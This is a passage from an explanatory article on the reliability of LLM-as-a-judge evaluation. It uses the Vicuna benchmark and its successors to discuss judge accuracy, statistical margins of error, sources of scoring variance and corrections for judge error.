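LLaMA and Vicuna were weak at math, so many of their mistakes were crude. JudgeBench uses subtler mistakes. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with answer keys from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. A program checked the answers, and GPT-4o-mini checked them again so that a correct solution in an unusual format would not count as wrong. The team kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced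 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

The same model wrote both answers, so they are similar in style, and a judge gains little from preferring one model's writing. But the method selects questions that GPT-4o answers unreliably, so the test is especially hard for GPT-4o. When Tan and colleagues built pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

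A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie in the other order.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, after writing its own answer | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
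| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's results as only slightly better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept to its guess when the answers were swapped would score 50%, but one that guessed separately for each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o was probably doing more than guessing, though not nearly enough to be useful on exam questions.

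OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before replying, did much better. It scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning effort and 80.9% at its highest, with the same prompt.

The best judges of 2026 get most of the pairs right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Norman and colleagues report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both studies counted a single verdict per pair, which is easier than the original rule. This should matter little for Gemini and Claude, since they changed only about 2% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

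Their percentages do seem slightly too high. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and the formula for kappa simplifies to:

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.841, which corresponds to 92% agreement, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875, or 94%. The published percentages probably leave out cases the judge called a tie. By this calculation, the two studies' top scores are nearly the same.

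Results for a given model can still differ a lot between studies. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% in Norman and colleagues' tests and 90.9% in Li, Miao and colleagues', while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Norman and colleagues' tests. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning. Li, Miao and colleagues allowed a little of it, but no written explanation. A model's published score as a judge may therefore not hold under other settings.

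### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Tan and colleagues also had the judge models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate at solving the questions as at judging between two answers, although judging ought to be easier. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

Results varied more by subject than these totals show. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the math problems but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because spotting a wrong step is easier than finding a right one. In coding, it solved 73.8% of the problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. All four models in this comparison were worse at judging programs than at writing them. A judge that only reads a program has to work out what it would do on every kind of input, which may be harder than writing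 one that works.

Similar totals don't prove that a model misjudges answers to the same questions it fails to solve. Krumdick and colleagues checked this for each question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the team added the 40 MT-bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the team dropped the 14% without a clear majority. Five of the six models then acted as judges.

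The next table shows the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, for different kinds of reference answer. It covers the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, so that GPT-4o's solutions could also serve as correct references.

| Reference shown to the judge | Questions the judge had solved | Questions it had not solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Written by a human expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
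| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Taken from another question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, the judges were poor at grading answers to questions they could not solve themselves. A correct reference removed most of that weakness, and GPT-4o's verified solutions helped almost as much as human ones. Whether someone has checked the reference apparently matters more than who wrote it. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

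Using an unchecked reference answer is risky. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer correctly, its kappa in pairwise comparisons was only 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. In the last row of the table, the judges followed a wrong reference even though they had solved many of the problems themselves.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026), however, swapped in different reference answers and reported that judges often failed to grade by the reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The two findings are compatible if a model follows the reference on a difficult finance calculation but not when it contradicts a familiar fact. Someone who corrects a common misconception in the answer key should therefore check that the judge grades by the correction.

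*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps a judge when it contains the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In one test, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.645 without help and 0.919 with the reference. Part of that gain is trivial, because a correct answer often just repeats the reference. When the judge checked summaries, which can be good in many ways, the reference seemed to make it object to correct sentences, although this effect was statistically uncertain.

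### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity*, the 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, shows how much the choice of test affects the apparent quality of a judge. It covers 21 models from nine companies, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and about 541,000 judgments. The judges worked through three sets of comparisons:

- MT-bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference
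- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled by correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer on chat, safety and reasoning

The team measured agreement with the labels on each set. It also repeated the judgments three to five times on the first two sets and used MT-bench to check for position and verbosity bias. In the next table, position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

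| Judge | Released | Kappa on MT-bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
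| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |

OpenAI's models barely improved as judges on MT-bench over two years, but their kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled. Across all 21 judges, the gap between best and worst was 0.135 on MT-bench and 0.604 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily have picked one that was poor at recognising correct answers.

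A judge's biases don't predict its correctness very well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias of all 21 judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger one and did far better on JudgeBench. The verbosity figures are too similar to distinguish the judges.

Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both consistent and biased. On MT-bench, it scored 0.988 out of 1 for repeatability but had a position bias of 12.5 percentage points. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B still scored 0.979 for repeatability but changed 37% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

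A judge can pass both of these checks and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 19% of the JudgeBench pairs and changed its verdict after a swap on 10.5%. A judge that changes its verdict is typically right in one order and wrong in the other, so about half of that 10.5%, or 5 percentage points, counts towards the 19% error rate. The other 14 points must come from pairs where GPT-5.4 preferred the wrong answer in both orders, and someone without the answer key couldn't detect those errors from its behaviour.

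The study recommends testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, and reporting kappa and position bias as well as repeatability. Some of these judges would probably do better with their built-in reasoning switched on.

Answer keys have errors too. Li, Miao and colleagues had a person check 26 cases from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and made-up answers, in which both GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper judge disagreed with the label. The evidence did not support the label in 24 of them. As judges improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

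### What a current judge can check in the Vicuna questions

Li, Miao and colleagues distinguish verdicts that a judge can read off the text from verdicts that it has to derive. They compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities and costs 277 times less. The two were within about two percentage points of each other on chat quality and on answers that came with evidence. JEV trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on math and 28 on logic puzzles. The Vicuna questions need both kinds of verdict:

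| Category | What a strong judge of 2026 can check | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The result and every step | A program that compares the result with the key |
| Coding | Whether a short program looks correct | Running the program on test inputs |
| Fermi | The multiplication and the rough size of the result | A plausible range instead of one figure |
| Knowledge, generic | Well-known facts and clear omissions | Reliable sources on the subject |
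| Common sense, counterfactual | The background facts and whether the argument holds together | Sources for the facts, but no model answer |
| Writing, roleplay | Whether the text has the requested form or character | A list of requirements, but no model answer |

The ten math and coding questions should no longer be a problem for judge models. They are far easier than the competition problems in JudgeBench, and even JEV was right at least 99% of the time on RewardBench's pairs of correct and faulty programs. But there is little reason to use a judge model where a program can check the answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that using a program to compare answers with the answer key was more precise than any other check it measured.

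Only part of an answer to a Fermi question can be marked right or wrong. A current judge should detect an arithmetic error, such as a lifetime total of blinks that doesn't equal the daily number multiplied by the days in a life. But if its reference answer is 415 million, it may mark down a well-argued estimate of 280 million, so the reference should give an acceptable range.

The evidence for knowledge and generic questions is less reassuring than the JudgeBench scores. Li, Miao and colleagues gave three judges 200 general answers with no source to check them against. People had labelled half of the answers as containing made-up content. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 53.5% to 56% of the answers, when guessing would give 50%, yet their average confidence was above 90%. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra. But most of the Vicuna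 questions produce long answers without a reference, and a judge can easily miss a false date in an otherwise good essay.

Counterfactual and roleplay questions have no right answer, so tests with known right answers cannot establish how well a judge grades them. A high score on JudgeBench, for example, does not show how well a judge grades a pirate speech or a description of a world without the plague.

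## How much eighty questions can show

Even a perfect judge would leave some doubt about the Vicuna results, because another 80 questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool, which makes the standard formulas for surveys usable. For a win rate, or any other share of questions, the 95% margin of error is:

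margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of questions. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. The margin for that share is 11 percentage points, so the plausible range is 34% to 56%.

| Number of questions | Margin when the share is near 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 (most categories) | 31 points |
| 80 (the whole benchmark) | 11 points |
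| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,070 | 3 points |

A chatbot that wins five of the ten roleplay questions could have a true win rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The three math questions allow only four results (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%), so a winning margin on them means little.

The 45% counts ties in Vicuna's favour, so its range of 34% to 56% doesn't show that Vicuna and ChatGPT may have been level, even though it includes 50%. If 17 of the 36 questions credited to Vicuna were ties, as the later swap test suggests, Vicuna won 19 and lost 44. That is 30% of the questions with a winner, with a range of 19% to 41%, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's lead. It is even less likely to explain Vicuna's wins over LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions, where the margin of error is under 7 points.

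These margins only cover the chance variation from using one set of questions instead of another made in the same way. They don't measure how the chatbots would do on requests from real users. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The Vicuna questions share no passages, so dependence between questions should matter much less here.

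### What pairing the answers gains

When two chatbots answer the same questions, both tend to score lower on the hard ones. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes this shared part. The standard error of the average difference is:

standard error = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) / n)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two chatbots' scores across the questions, and r is the correlation between the scores. If both standard deviations are 2 points and r is 0.5, the margin on 80 questions is 0.44 points, compared with 0.62 when the evaluator ignores the pairing. Using the pairing narrows the margin as much as doubling the number of questions would.

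ChatGPT averaged 0.69 points more than Vicuna, which exceeds both margins. With the smaller margin, Vicuna's relative score could plausibly be between about 87% and 97%. Bard's lead of 0.11 points is well within either margin. The standard deviations and the correlation are invented, but LMSYS published the scores for every question, so anyone can calculate the real ones. Pairing doesn't make a win rate from side-by-side verdicts any more precise, since each verdict already compares two answers to the same question.

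An evaluator planning a test also wants a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real difference. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions about how difficulty varies, two chatbots would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for a test of 80 right-or-wrong questions to have that chance. Averaging ten answers per question lowers the required difference to about 11 points.

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example seems to contain a mistake, because on its stated assumptions the variance of the paired difference should be 1/12, not 1/9. Correcting this would reduce the number to about 730. Both numbers are many times the 80 questions in the Vicuna benchmark.

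### Five sources of variation

Asking more questions reduces only some of the uncertainty in a judged score. The score can change with the choice of questions, random sampling by the chatbot and by the judge, the wording of the judge's prompt and the version of the judge.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used tests with known answers to separate the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to randomness in the models' answers. In most paired comparisons, which look at the difference between two models on each question, the randomness in the answers contributed more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result if their scores are neither paired nor averaged over several answers. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging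 lowers it to between 2 and 4. LMSYS could not average in this way because it took only one answer per question from each chatbot.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) added the judge to this calculation, using MT-bench, which also has 80 questions. Five models answered each question ten times, and the same five models scored every answer on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the variance of a single score for two of the models, and how much of it remains after averaging over 80 questions, with one answer per question and one judge.

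| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B, one score | Qwen 2.5 7B, average of 80 | GPT-5.2, one score | GPT-5.2, average of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | 1.530 | 0.019 | 0.634 | 0.008 |
| Chatbot's random sampling | 0.266 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Choice of judge | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Everything else, including the judge's random sampling | 1.486 | 0.019 | 0.564 | 0.007 |

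Averaging over the 80 questions divides every variance in the table by 80 except the judge's, because the same judge scores all the questions. The choice of judge typically moves Qwen's average by 0.97 points (the square root of 0.947), compared with 0.20 for the other three sources combined.

The judges were stricter with some models than with others, which can change the ranking in a way that uniform strictness cannot. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. In repeated trials, a single judge picked at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time. Zhu and colleagues propose having the judges take turns, which reduced this to 20% for the same number of judgments. They used the panel's average as the standard, so their figures cannot reveal errors that all five judges share.

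### Repeating and rewording the judge's task

The judge's verdicts are not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of answers to 500 difficult prompts several times, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Change to the judge | Questions whose outcome changed | Change in the score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None, the same setup again | 21.2% | About 1 point |
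| Accuracy as the main criterion | 26.9% | −0.5 |
| Verdict without reasoning, and fewer other instructions | 41.6% | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 38.3% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | 35.0% | −4.0 |

The overall score hardly changed between runs because the changes in individual outcomes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Changes cancel out less completely with fewer questions. On 80 questions, the same rate would mean 17 changed outcomes, and if each were worth half a win in a random direction, the win rate would typically move by 2.6 points. Close contests were the least stable, with outcomes changing on 43% of the questions the judge had called a tie but on only about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

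Even a small change in scores can affect a ranking. Three runs of Yorke's standard setup placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's scoring ten times and found that the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. Single scores are noisier than averages. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), differences between repeated scores for the same item made up 44.7% of the total variance.

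The effect of rewording a prompt has to be measured against this background. Some of the outcomes that changed under Yorke's accuracy-first prompt would have changed anyway, and the prompt accounts for only about 6.7 percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares 25 judges' agreement across reworded prompts with their agreement when the prompt stays the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with ordered grades and by at most 0.057 on the others.

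A prompt wording that suits one judge may not suit another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy, and 5.6% to particular combinations of the two. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the judge accounts for 43.8% of the variance on a safety benchmark. Temperature and prompt wording had almost no effect on their own, but combinations of prompt and judge contributed 12.4%.

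Studies of judges also have sampling error. The 52.7% agreement between GPT-4 and people on the Vicuna questions has a margin of error of 11 points. With 400 comparisons from MT-bench, Soumik had a margin of about 5 points and could detect only improvements of at least 4 to 5 points.

### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes systematic errors will give the wrong win rate however many questions it grades. In a comparison of Vicuna with another chatbot, leaving ties aside, two numbers describe these errors:

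- Sensitivity is how often the judge prefers Vicuna's answer when people prefer it.
- Specificity is how often the judge prefers the other chatbot's answer when people prefer that one.

The judge's verdicts for Vicuna consist of the wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

People can estimate the sensitivity and specificity by judging a small sample of the same kind of comparison. Solving the equation for the true rate then gives the correction:

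true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge picks Vicuna on 60% of the questions and has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or 61.5%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this rate. With the same judge, a chatbot whose true rate is 30% would score 39.5% and one whose true rate is 90% would score 78.5%, so measured differences between chatbots are 65% of the true ones.

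Asking 8,000 questions instead of 80 would narrow the range around the observed 60% to between 58.9% and 61.1%. This range would be more precise but would exclude the true rate of 61.5%.

The formula comes from medical statistics, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments, its standard error is √V / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where V is the sum of three terms:

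- observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n
- (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀
- true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

People label 200 further comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates, preferring Vicuna in 100 and the other chatbot in 100. If the judge grades 80 questions, the corrected 61.5% has a margin of error of 18 points. If it grades 8,000, the margin is still 8 points, because the 200 labels leave its error rates uncertain.

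Human labels on 200 random questions would alone give a win rate with a margin of 7 points, so this judge would add nothing. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% before correcting its results can beat using the human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, including Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons. Vicuna's benchmark is small enough that people could judge all 80 questions themselves.

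The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six chatbots from 2023, including Vicuna-13B, but its effect on their ranking was mixed. When people labelled 10% of the comparisons, the correction raised the share of trials that gave the correct order from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. With GPT-4.1, the share fell from 86% to 46% because the small labelled sample added noise. When people labelled 40% of the comparisons, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

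It is a more serious problem if the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A value of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information, and dividing by a value as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any mistake. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. An evaluator should therefore have people label answers from each chatbot, particularly if one writes longer answers and the judge tends to reward length.

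Another method corrects the judge's overall rate by adding the human rate minus the judge's rate, both measured on the labelled sample. Fiedler found that a refined version, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. Lee and colleagues object that this kind of correction is biased when the true rate in the labelled sample differs from the true rate in the full test. Labelling a random sample of the test itself avoids this problem.

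### When the judge disappears

Nobody can repeat the original grading through OpenAI's standard service any more. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on 26 March 2026. This was almost certainly the version that graded Vicuna, because the next one dates from June 2023. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the June version, gpt-4-0613, and the general name "gpt-4" on 23 October 2026. By November, it no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated access to withdrawn models, but it never released GPT-4's weights, so outsiders can't run the model on their own.

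Newer studies have the same problem. Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 in October 2026 so that others could repeat the work, but OpenAI plans to shut that version down on 14 January 2027.

Readers can still partly reproduce the Vicuna results from the answers and reviews in LMSYS's *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023). They can add up the scores again, count the ties included in the 45%, calculate the paired margins and compare GPT-4's explanations with the answers. A new judge or a group of people can also assess the same answers.

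The March version of GPT-4 is no longer available, so researchers can't measure how much its scores varied between runs or how it would have responded to a different prompt. They also can't use it to score a new chatbot on the original scale. To compare a new chatbot with the old ones, they would have to grade both the old and new answers with a current judge.

A current judge could also give Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's score and still disagree with GPT-4 on individual questions. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the overall score moved by only 0.2 points, but more than a third of the individual outcomes changed. To make an evaluation repeatable, researchers can use a judge with downloadable weights and store a copy of them with the answers.

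## How the benchmark was used and what replaced it

LMSYS published its questions, prompts and scripts, so any group with access to GPT-4 could score its own chatbot. Some groups did this in the following months and reported the result as a share of ChatGPT's score. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues cited ten other works that had used a strong model as a judge, though not all of them used these questions.

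### Guanaco and "99.3% of ChatGPT"

*QLoRA*, the May 2023 paper that introduced the Guanaco chatbots, reported that the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark after 24 hours of training on one GPU. To tune such a large model on one GPU, Dettmers and colleagues compressed the base model's weights to 4 bits each, froze them, and trained only a small number of added weights.

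Guanaco did not get its style from ChatGPT. It was trained on conversations from OpenAssistant, a project that forbade contributors to use GPT models. Guanaco's developers also searched those conversations for the 80 test questions and found no matches.

Dettmers and colleagues used LMSYS's formula but had GPT-4 score each pair of answers in both orders. The last row of the table shows the result of the same formula for the MT-bench scores in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, from June 2023.

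| Share of ChatGPT's score | Guanaco-65B | Guanaco-33B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna benchmark, ChatGPT's answer first | 96.7% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna benchmark, ChatGPT's answer second | 101.9% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Vicuna benchmark, average of both orders | 99.3% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| MT-bench | 81% | 82% | 80% |

Guanaco-65B scored slightly below or slightly above ChatGPT, depending on the order of the answers. Vicuna's 91.2% is close to LMSYS's original 92%, which probably came from the same order. Open Assistant, another chatbot in the paper, has exactly the same figures as Vicuna, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

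Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that their headline figure had a margin of error of 4.4 points, giving a plausible range of 95% to 104%, which overlapped with Bard's. They suspected that the margins were wide because nobody had defined what an 8 out of 10 means, and recommended pairwise comparisons instead. They also ran a larger test on 953 messages from OpenAssistant users. GPT-4's votes in that test put ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco-65B, at 1015 Elo points to 1008, even though the messages came from the same collection as Guanaco's training data.

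*QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs*, the paper that introduced Guanaco, warns that a model's benchmark score probably depends on how closely its training data resembles the test, and that a convenient benchmark can steer a whole field. When the same base model was tuned on FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks, it did better than Guanaco on MMLU (63.9 against 62.2) but got only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. The models' Hugging Face page adds that results on other tasks "could be very different".

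On MT-bench, Guanaco-65B dropped to 81% of GPT-3.5's score, slightly below the 33-billion-parameter version. The follow-up questions in MT-bench explain little of this, since Guanaco-33B had only 85% of GPT-3.5's score on the first turn alone. The main reason is probably that the questions were harder, though the grading method had also changed, and the version of ChatGPT may have too. Human voters on Chatbot Arena rated Guanaco-33B more favorably. They put it 65 Elo points below GPT-3.5, which means that GPT-3.5 would win about 59% of the time. LMSYS had no Arena rating for Guanaco-65B.

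The 99.3% figure was still cited after these corrections. The Decoder's *Guanaco is a ChatGPT competitor trained on a single GPU* had the subheading "Open-source model Guanaco reaches ChatGPT level". More than two years later, the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) presented the figure as "a testament to QLoRA's efficiency".

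### One name for several scoring methods

The name "Vicuna benchmark" soon came to mean the questions, regardless of how the answers were scored. Wijeratne and Marikar used it in their 2023 study of Eluwa, a family of small chatbots they built for about $40. But they had GPT-4 grade each answer on its own, without a rival answer, and they replaced LMSYS's four criteria with relevance, coherence and informational value. They also added a rule that an action counted as useful only if the answer contained its result, because the underlying OPT models tended to reply that they would start work right away. Their totals can't be meaningfully compared with LMSYS's, although both are out of 800.

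Even within the study, the totals are hard to interpret. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model scored 287 and the 2.7-billion-parameter one scored 125, and Wijeratne and Marikar did not know why. GPT-4 also ignored the minimum of 1 point per answer, giving the larger model 4 points for its ten Fermi answers and none for its three math answers. Correcting this would add only about 21 points, far less than the gap of 162.

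After the longest tuning, the 6.7-billion-parameter Eluwa scored 10 out of 100 for writing and the 1.3-billion-parameter one scored 54, a gap that is hard to explain by ability. Length may have played a part, since the larger model was curt, while the smaller one's family tended to answer with invented blog posts that included author biographies. Chance may also have mattered, because the chatbots answered at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their output vary a good deal.

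### MT-bench, the team's own replacement

LMSYS archived the Vicuna questions at the end of June 2023 and advised against using them, because they were too easy and the method did not deal with position bias. Their replacement, MT-bench, also has 80 questions, but Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand. After studying what people typed into Chatbot Arena, they chose eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities. Each has ten questions, so math and coding together make up a quarter of the set instead of an eighth. MT-bench reuses at least one topic from the old set, a travel blog post about Hawaii.

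Each question has a follow-up. After the post about Hawaii, the user asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with A, which is quite hard to do but easy to check. One math question asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the follow-up asks for an x that makes the function zero. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a chatbot that answered the first question correctly can use x = 2 for the follow-up.

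The follow-up questions changed the ranking of some chatbots. WizardLM-13B, another tuned version of LLaMA, beat Vicuna-13B on the first turn by 7.12 to 6.81 but lost on the second by 5.59 to 5.96. A test with only single questions would have ranked WizardLM-13B higher, which would have misled anyone who wanted a chatbot for longer conversations.

GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The final score is the average over 160 answers. For the second turn, the prompt includes the whole conversation, because GPT-4 had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier reply when the team split the turns into separate prompts. For math and reasoning questions, the prompt also includes a reference solution that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. Krumdick and colleagues later found faults in 15 of these 40 solutions.

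MT-bench soon became too easy as well. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 at the launch, so later models could beat it by only about one point. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested how well MT-bench separated 20 leading models of early 2024. They resampled the judgments 100 times to get a confidence interval for each model's score, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. They found 43 such pairs out of 190, or 22.6%.

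MT-bench is very unlikely to do better with the strongest models of 2026. When Zhu and colleagues had five models score one another's MT-bench answers that year, the judges disagreed about which model was best. Researchers also use the set to study judges, because it comes with thousands of human votes. Norman and colleagues, for example, used it in their audit of 21 judge models.

### More questions, then harder ones

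AlpacaEval, which began as a development tool for Stanford's Alpaca project, has about ten times as many questions as the Vicuna benchmark. Its 805 instructions reduce the margin of error on a win rate from 11 points to about 3.5. Every chatbot is also compared with the same opponent, so a new model's result can be added directly to the existing table. In the version Dubois and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge, which is a problem if judges favour their own answers. They later added the correction for length.

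Many of AlpacaEval's instructions are simple. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the capital of Australia?", which a strong chatbot and a middling one will both answer correctly. It also counts more than 20 requests for recipes. Only 6% of AlpacaEval's tasks involve coding and 3% mathematics.

Arena-Hard selects difficult questions asked by real users, whereas GPT-4 wrote the Vicuna questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or having several parts. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a low average score, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

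The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution, then compares the chatbot's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, seeing the two answers in both orders. That old model is no longer available, but its stored answers are still used for the comparison. Testing a chatbot costs about $20. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs, nearly four times as many as MT-bench.

Making the questions harder also made them less varied. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. Their own benchmark, WildBench, has 1,024 tasks from a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots, with roughly the same mix of topics as the collection. They removed tasks that three strong models all rated as easy, and people reviewed the rest. The average request has 979 characters, compared with 202 in MT-bench, and some include up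 to four earlier turns. The team also had the tasks withheld from the public version of the collection to keep them out of training data.

WildBench also gives the judge more guidance. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which two models drafted and people reviewed. One question for an essay on the G20 summit is whether it has more than 1,200 words, as the user requested. In pairwise comparisons, each chatbot faces three opponents of different strength, and a slight win can become a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

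When GPT-4 Turbo grades single answers, the prompt defines each range of scores. Lin and colleagues then subtract 5 from each score and double the result, so a barely acceptable answer counts as zero. Applied to the original Vicuna results, this rescaling would have given Vicuna 81% of ChatGPT's total score instead of 92%.

### Criteria written by experts

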